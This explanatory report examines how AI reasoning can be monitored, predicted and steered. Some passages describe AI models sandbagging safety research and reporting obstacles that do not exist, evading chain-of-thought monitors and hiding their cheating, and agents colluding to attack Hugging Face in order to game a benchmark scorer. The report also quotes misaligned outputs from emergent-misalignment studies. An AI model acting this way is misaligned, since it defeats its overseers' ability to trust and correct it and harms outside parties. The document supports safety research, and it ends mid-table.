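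Looping mainly saves parameters, because the model reuses one block instead of having many, but it doesn't reduce the computation in each pass. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra pass delays the next token, and that standard software stores a separate set of intermediate results for each pass, so memory use grows too. Geiping and colleagues reduced memory use by letting later passes overwrite earlier results, with no loss on a test of conversation. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that looping has a clear advantage over both written working and Coconut because it does not lengthen the sequence the model has to process.

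Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the extra computation that their additional passes require. The savings could occur if those passes replaced much of the written reasoning, but they do not follow from the design itself.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

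On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", another name for looped layers, in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it was about to release. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. *Neuralese* is an informal name for reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

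OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the example with the boxes, that would let Astra follow at most eight steps between written numbers instead of four, so it would still have to write something down to follow a trail of 12. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to the same statement. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers described the looping as limited, which nearly confirms that Astra uses loops, but the remarks he quotes from Pachocki don't mention them.

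Pachocki gave a ratio and no number of layers or passes. A blog post published the next day, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, guesses that Astra has three or four loops. The main claims therefore have very different support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra repeats some of its layers | One unnamed source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4 | Pachocki's public statement |
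| Astra uses three or four loops | A blogger's guess |
| Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models | OpenAI's own published tests |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

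Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now. Huginn shows that such a model is possible, since it was trained with about 32 passes on average and also worked with 64. It is less clear that a company would gain much by turning the number up. According to an AI-written summary of the research in the same blog post, the largest looped model so far uses only two loops.

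Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objected to the argument that limited depth makes a model safe. Experts on the theory of computation had told him that such a limit helps only if it is very low. A rough calculation supports him. According to the post, experiments on open models suggest that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If so, doubling the layers would multiply that length by about six. The post's author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

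The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks critics are wrong to single out looped models. He argues that repeating layers does not suppress written reasoning, and that making an ordinary model larger also lets it do more computation before it writes. The table of boxes supports him, because the 12-layer network writes as little as the loop does. The difference is that a company can run a trained loop more times, whereas deepening an ordinary network means adding layers and training them. A rule covering only loops would miss larger ordinary models, so a limit on the depth between written tokens would make more sense.

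### What OpenAI's tests found

Whatever Astra's design is, OpenAI found in tests that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing or about to do. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for Astra, which reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

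OpenAI also measured *controllability*, which is how often a model follows instructions to change the way it writes its reasoning. A high score is a concern for monitoring because a model that can control how it writes its reasoning could also leave things out. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives scores of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

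OpenAI concluded in its safety overview that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence came from tests that told the model to evade them. The company found no sign of reasoning encoded in ordinary text, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require. This would be expected if its depth is limited, because a long calculation would still have to pass through the text.

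In an independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without written working were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. If Fable had a 50% chance of solving a task, Astra would have about a 90% chance. The test cannot show whether loops, size or better training made the difference.

### Why readable reasoning is useful and fragile

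In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), more than 40 researchers, including Pachocki, had warned that this kind of monitoring might not last. They argue that reasoning in human language gives people a rare chance to look for an intention to misbehave. Because monitoring misses some misbehaviour, they recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also ask companies to consider how their development decisions affect whether reasoning can be monitored.

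The limit on depth is a large part of why reading a model's reasoning works. If a model can't finish a plan between one word and the next, some of the plan has to appear in its writing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, shows that the text can also influence what a model does. The model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 could not have influenced its answer, because the model wrote the account after giving the answer.

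A reward for correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable or complete. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild example. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a more serious one. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. In matched coding tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. One researcher said they had no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly.

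*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) examines the causes of the decline. It uses two indirect measures, controllability and the ability to solve problems without written working. It finds that models do better without written working when their base model has a lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Some changes of architecture also improve performance without written working. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

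In September, Pachocki attributed the downward trend to causes independent of architecture. The November study, which he co-authored, partly supports him, since better text prediction is enough to strengthen unwritten reasoning. But it also lists some architectural changes as causes, so the critics were right to ask about Astra's design.

Neither measure shows that a model is deceiving anyone. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping monitors. Still, models are clearly becoming harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By November, its card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

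A company could keep more of the reasoning in writing by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Earlier OpenAI research found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes less, according to Inc. Russia. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who helped write the 2025 paper, were pressing for industry-wide commitments on monitorability when OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October 2026. They believe they were dismissed for this. OpenAI denies it and accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, Understanding AI reports.

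### Translating activations into text

If a model does more of its reasoning between words, an observer can try to read the vectors instead. Hao and colleagues took Coconut's first vector on a mathematics problem and ran it through the step that normally chooses a word. The resulting words often matched intermediate results in the calculation. This is encouraging, but the model was small and its vectors had taken the place of written steps. If a model had developed its own intermediate ideas, they might not correspond to any words.

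The Decoder describes a more ambitious attempt, Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders. One network, the verbaliser, turns a vector from inside a model into an English description. A second network, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original.

As a simplified example, suppose the vector is (0.9, 0.8), where the first number represents "medical question" and the second "written in French". The reconstructor might turn the description "a medical question" into (0.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.64, and "a medical question in French" into (0.9, 0.7), with an error of 0.01. Training therefore favours the fuller description. But adding "about 36 tablets" to that description might leave the rebuilt vector unchanged, even if the question mentions no tablets.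 Training would not penalise this invented detail, because it compares only the vectors.

Invented details are a problem. Anthropic found that the descriptions got general topics right about 64% of the time, but got specific quotations and numbers right only 24% of the time.

The best evidence that the descriptions can be informative is a case the researchers could check independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that its training data paired English prompts with answers in other languages, and they later found such data. In another test, automated agents had to diagnose a deliberate fault in a model. They identified the cause in only 12% of attempts with the descriptions, and almost never with other methods.

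Anthropic also used the method to look for thoughts that a model did not write down. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had the chance to blackmail him. It refused. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the method's descriptions did. In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion more than 5% of the time, while the written reasoning hardly mentioned it in most of them.

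A single description of this kind is weak evidence because the method often invents details. A consistent difference across many evaluations is more convincing, but it does not show that the suspicion changed what the model did. Only an experiment that altered the activity could show that, as with the unused circles in the networks that learned to add.

The method also takes a lot of compute and reads only one layer at a time. It would be harder to use on a looped network, which produces a new internal state on every pass. Huginn produces 32 states for each token at its usual setting, and an observer who read only the last would miss the steps that led to it.

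## How far learned thinking can be predicted

Reading a model's reasoning, in words or in vectors, can reveal what the model is doing at that moment. Developers also want to know beforehand what it will do. They may try to predict its average performance, its behavior in a particular situation, or the method it will use internally. They can get one of these right and the others wrong.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

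When a club player faces Deep Blue, everyone can predict who will win, but nobody can predict the computer's tenth move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would play could play at least as well by making the same moves. Engineers who build a program stronger than themselves therefore cannot always foresee its moves unaided. As a program improves, people become surer of the result but less sure of the next move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

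The Elo scale puts a number on the part that people can predict:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to win about 91% of the available game points, counting a draw as half a point. The calculation needs only the two ratings and no knowledge of how either player thinks.

Predicting the outcome of a system's choices depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that Deep Blue's programmers could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves, because they knew how it ranked positions. The prediction also depends on future opponents resembling past ones. No one could have predicted from KataGo's rating that a weak player could beat it by surrounding a ring of its stones.

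Knowing how a system works is different from being able to predict what it will do. Deep Blue's engineers wrote its search algorithm but still had to run the program to find out its next move. Anyone can predict the answers of the networks that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, because the answers are all correct. But researchers disagree about how the networks reach them.

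### Scaling laws

Average performance is the easiest of these things to predict. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to models that developers have already trained, that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computing power used. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the usual form for size:

loss ∝ N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as models grow. If α is 0.1, for example, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Starting from an invented loss of 3.00, the formula gives:

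| Parameters | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.00 | 20 |
| 10 billion | 2.38 | 11 |
| 100 billion | 1.89 | 7 |

The smallest model is in effect choosing among 20 tokens, and the largest among seven. A developer who had trained several small models could forecast the loss of the largest before training it. Fitted formulas often add a constant because nobody can predict text perfectly, which keeps the loss above zero.

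The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so it may barely change when a model learns a new skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns enough arithmetic to raise its probability for the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045, which is too little to see on the loss curve.

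The loss doesn't identify the method either. It hardly moved while Nanda's network was building its circles.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability *emergent* when it is unexpected and appears only in models above a certain size or level of ability. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the apparent jumps in ability come from coarse measures. With a continuous measure, the same abilities improve smoothly. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the debate.

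Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement in accuracy on each digit looks like a sudden new ability in the test scores. Someone who had recorded the per-digit accuracy could have predicted the jump.

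But a person who needs the sum gets little from an answer with nine correct digits, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. It is also hard to choose a smooth measure before knowing which ability to look for, as Nanda and colleagues found. In their network, even the test loss, a continuous measure, dropped suddenly. This result comes from one tiny network, so it doesn't settle the dispute about larger models, but it shows that some jumps don't come from coarse scoring.

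Rao and colleagues point out that researchers have no smooth, well-calibrated measure of undesirable behavior. Researchers mostly rely on another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A system can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained an agent on many levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end.

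When the coin was in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The small adding system had the same problem when it trained only on 3 + 4.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, to distinguish it from a failure in which the agent can no longer do anything sensible. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through a new level, one in which the agent is pursuing some goal and one in which it is following an unoptimised policy. The goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation than the second.

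For an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently in a new setting, its training must be varied enough to teach robust skills. The training must also contain some proxy, such as the right-hand end of the level, that goes along with the reward there but not later. Langosco and colleagues think almost every real-world problem meets the first condition and that proxies are common in complex environments, so the result depends mainly on which goal is easier for the network to learn. That is hard to predict. In one experiment they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, though its reward had favoured neither.

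Different parts of one agent can learn different proxies. In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimated future reward associated reward with a location in the level, while the part that chose the moves learned to move in a particular direction.

The agent sought the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that placing it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to learn to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning on the new levels without reward information from them. The first two remedies were easy because the experimenters knew which coincidence to break, but nobody has a list of the coincidences in a large language model's training data.

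### Whether a network can have an objective of its own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that a trained system might pursue an objective its designers did not choose.

A learning algorithm is an *optimiser* because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimiser*. The network it produces need not be an optimiser itself. An image classifier makes few errors because training selected it for that, but it does not search for anything when it labels a photograph.

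However, training might produce a network that searches, comparing possible actions by how well they serve some internal objective. Such a network, called a *mesa-optimiser*, could do better on varied tasks because it can work out a response instead of storing one for every situation. The evidence that training can produce search has grown since 2019, with the planning found in the Sokoban agent and in Leela's chess network. But Leela's habits sometimes overrode its look-ahead, so finding search inside a network does not establish that the search controls what the network does.

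The next step in the argument is that training may not give the network the intended objective. Reward depends only on what the system does during training, so any internal objective that leads to the same behaviour there will earn the same reward. CoinRun partly supports this by showing a gap between the reward and the behaviour, but a simple habit of moving right would produce the same runs as an internal goal of reaching the end. Langosco's definition covers agents that *appear* to pursue a goal and does not require the network to represent one.

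Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly capable system with the wrong objective may seek power or deceive its operators, since both would help with many different goals. Their game agents provide no evidence for this, because the games had no operators to deceive.

Hägele and colleagues object that the argument assumes a system that pursues its objective coherently over a long period. Their measurements are the stronger reason to doubt this assumption. The researchers also point out that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed objective. That carries little weight by itself, because only a tiny fraction of possible networks can add, and training finds those.

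### Errors that become more random

If a model answers the same question many times, its average squared error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average answer to the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that alternates between 6 and 8 averages 7, so its bias² is 9 and its variance is 1. A model that alternates between 8 and 14 averages 11, so its bias² is 1 and its variance is 9. Both have a mean squared error of 10, but variance accounts for 10% of it in the first case and 90% in the second. Hägele and colleagues call this share *error-incoherence*. It should be low for a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal and high for one that fails at random.

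The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent, although accuracy was similar.

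Model size had no single effect on how consistent errors were. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained transformers to imitate a hand-written optimiser as it moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the transformers grew, their bias (systematic error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so they learned which way to move before they could do so reliably.

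Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes beyond their tests, which used only models from 2025 and tasks with clear right answers that matched what training had rewarded. Where designers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. Error-incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise even while a model makes fewer mistakes. A model that answers science questions erratically could still have a consistent aim in some other setting.

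If a system's errors are random, a developer can forecast how often it will fail, but not when. Averaging several answers reduces these errors, because the average of ten independent answers has a tenth of the variance of a single answer. An agent whose actions cannot be undone can rarely use this method.

### Misconduct that spreads from a narrow task

Further training on one narrow task can change a model's behavior well beyond that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before the training. It suggested that a user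 who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before these results were published had not expected them.

The effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or when they used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, for example for teaching. They infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as the content. The rate was near zero in weaker models and about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1, so a test on a weaker model could have missed the problem.

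Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the reason narrow training can cause broad misalignment. They compared the model's internal features before and after such training and found one, which they named the "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Reinforcement learning on bad advice also produced broad misalignment, even though a reward carries little information. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may activate a character the model has already learned. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code.

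Other work supports the idea that the character exists before narrow training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for matches to such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant part of a model's representation before any narrow training.

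In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account and argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's representation. After training, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing its content cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. Distance made no difference when the researchers instead instructed a model to play an evil character.

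This is limited progress in prediction. The correlation applies to averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so it is more useful for predicting responses to types of question than single answers. A developer can also use it to predict where harm will appear, but only once somebody knows that the data set causes harm. The two accounts may be compatible, since a model could have learned a malicious character that appears mostly on prompts like those in its narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before the narrow training helps to predict its later answers.

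Details of the data can also mislead researchers. Rao and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on safe financial advice, and it seemed to become permanently resistant to further bad training. But the safe answers were longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal. In July 2026, by contrast, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked towards a shared goal for days while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI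 describes as highly persistent.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the benchmark's automatic scorer. Many had tasks that an unintended fault had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. They hoped Hugging Face's systems held information about the scorer.

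The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had already been part of the exchange for some hours, over 90% soon took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

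The incident counts against the idea that advanced systems will fail only in scattered, aimless ways. Whether the agents had an internal objective of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe is less clear. An outcome reward would reinforce something close to seeking a passing score by any available means. Yet some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which would be strange for a system pursuing only its own score. Some of them believed they could no longer pass, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

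METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had only six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They based their account of the motives on what the agents under investigation wrote, which may leave out some of what drove those agents.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident". Someone who knew that the agents were skilled and persistent could have predicted that they would keep trying, but not, from that alone, that they would target a company outside the test.

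### Rules that people can read

Hand-written programs also fail in cases their authors did not foresee. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 2000, such a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 00 − 65 = −65. The rule had worked for decades because the two years were always in the same century, much as "go right" worked while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

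A programmer who reads the written rule can work out before the year 2000 which dates will go wrong, what the result will be and how to correct it. Nobody can read the CoinRun agent's weights in that way, so Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin and watch what the agent did.

Reading a program's rules becomes less useful as they accumulate. MYCIN had almost 500 rules, which made nearly 125,000 pairs that might interact. Reading is also of limited use for Deep Blue, even though its search can be described briefly. The July incident also began partly because the people who designed the benchmark did not notice that some of its tasks were impossible.

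Written and learned systems tend to differ in how they handle cases their designers didn't consider. A program like MYCIN has no rule for a broken leg, so it cannot diagnose one, and a physician can see why. A neural network produces some output for any input it can accept. That makes it useful in situations nobody planned for, but its mistakes can look just like its correct answers. The network Brooks described gave a speed limit for a stop sign with tape on it, and nothing in the output marked it as a guess.

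## How learned thinking can be steered and limited

Designers can influence what a network learns and restrict what it does even when they cannot read its procedure. Most methods work during training, by changing the rewards or the examples. Others alter the network's internal activity or only check its output.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

An outcome reward gives full marks to a muddled solution that happens to end in the right answer. The obvious remedy is to add a *process reward*, which scores each step.

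In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They counted wrong answers, and correct answers reached with at least one step that human readers judged wrong. Some versions used a *reward model*, a second network trained to score solutions.

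| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with a reward model trained on results | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL with a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, teaching the model human steps hardly changed its answers but cut the faulty reasoning behind them by almost half. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, a reward model that had learned only from results did as well as one that had learned from steps. Its scores agreed better with people's judgements of the steps than with the results it was trained to predict. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their problems. The figures for wrong steps are also noisy. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both readers must see a mistake, and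 31.7% if one is enough.

OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder, competition-style mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82. If one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, and that step's low probability marks where the mistake is.

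This reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems when choosing among many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on results and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they showed that step labels make a better judge but did not show whether the labels change how a model reasons.

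Human labels are expensive, so developers now mostly generate step scores automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish a solution several times from a given step and scores the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. Another method, PRIME, derives step scores from the results alone. Both save labour, but they remove the human approval of each step's reasoning that made step rewards attractive for safety. An automatic score shows only that a step tends to lead to the right answer, which an invalid step can also do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that badly specified step rewards are easier to exploit than result rewards.

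Human approval has its own drawback, because it favours steps that people recognise as good. Someone marking AlphaZero's moves one at a time would probably have penalised it for trading its queen for a knight and a bishop.

### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning from its graders

Grading a model's written reasoning can also teach it to write reasoning that looks good. Suppose a coding model writes that it will pass a test by cheating, and a grader penalises the attempt for that sentence. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and only the second keeps the reward for passing. In 2025 Bowen Baker and other OpenAI researchers found that a model trained against a monitor, a second model that reads its reasoning, could learn to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

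OpenAI therefore tries to leave the chain of thought out of the reward. It compares the chain of thought to a private space where a model, like a person, isn't punished for "thought crimes". In guidelines of 29 September 2026, the company recommended that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also advise developers to penalise attempts to exploit a test and to avoid rewarding reward hacks. DeepSeek mildly broke the rule against grading reasoning with its language reward for R1, which graded the reasoning text only for its language.

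Companies have broken this rule by accident. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training its Mythos model, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI later found that graders had access to the reasoning in some of its training, including 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

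OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning had probably done little harm, because the graders' scores hardly depended on the reasoning and a measure of monitorability had stayed steady. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees but describes a case that this evidence would not reveal. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to move any average, yet training on a vast number of attempts might still teach the model to leave the remark out. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such signs.

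*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewarding a model for safe-looking answers can change its reasoning, even when the reasoning is hidden from the grader. This can happen in two ways. The habit of looking safe can spread from the answer to the reasoning before it. And because the model writes its answer after its reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe answer more likely, so the reward reinforces both. By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that rewarding checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, even when that isn't the goal, although training with longer reasoning may reduce the gain.

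### Training the reasoning to be informative

A developer could instead reward reasoning for how much it reveals. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this without a grader that decides whether the reasoning looks good. They measure how much the reasoning helps to predict the output, a quantity called *mutual information*. For each question the model makes several attempts, and each attempt earns

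reward = [log P(output given its own reasoning) − log (average P(output) over all the attempts' reasoning)] / length of output

Suppose a model makes two attempts at a yes-or-no question, and the first ends in "yes". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the first attempt's reasoning and 0.1 after the second's. The average is 0.5, so the first attempt gets a reward of log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If the probability of "yes" were 0.5 in both cases, the reasoning would give no information about the answer and the reward would be 0. The method also caps the rewards of the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training concentrates on the rest.

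A model could earn this reward with a private code, for example by starting with "Well" before every yes and "So" before every no. To discourage this, the training includes a penalty that grows as the model's outputs after a given piece of reasoning differ more from what the original model would output after the same reasoning. "Well" did not make a yes more likely in the original model, so using the code would increase the penalty.

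Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less useful. They had trained the first, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that shorter chains of thought tend to be less monitorable. Another language model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, and on a set of difficult science questions the rating had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 24% on AIME problems, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it claims recovery of "most or all" of the lost monitorability.

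The second model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, had learned to write programs that passed the coding tests it could see but did not really work, and to hide this from a monitor. The third, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, answered customers' questions and denied that products had defects. It had learned to disguise its reasoning from documents alone, which described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown.

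| Model | Misconduct before | Misconduct after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
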